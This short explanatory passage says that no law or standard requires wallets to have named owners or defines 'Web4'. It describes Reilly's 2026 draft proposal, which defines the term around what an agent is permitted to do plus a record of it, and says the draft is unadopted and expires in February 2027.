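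Neither law requires a wallet to have a named owner, and neither does any technical standard for "Web4". In *Web4*, Reilly (2026) found the term in wide use without a technical definition and proposed one, which covers what an agent has permission to do and includes a record of it. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted internet standard, and it expires in February 2027 unless he renews it.
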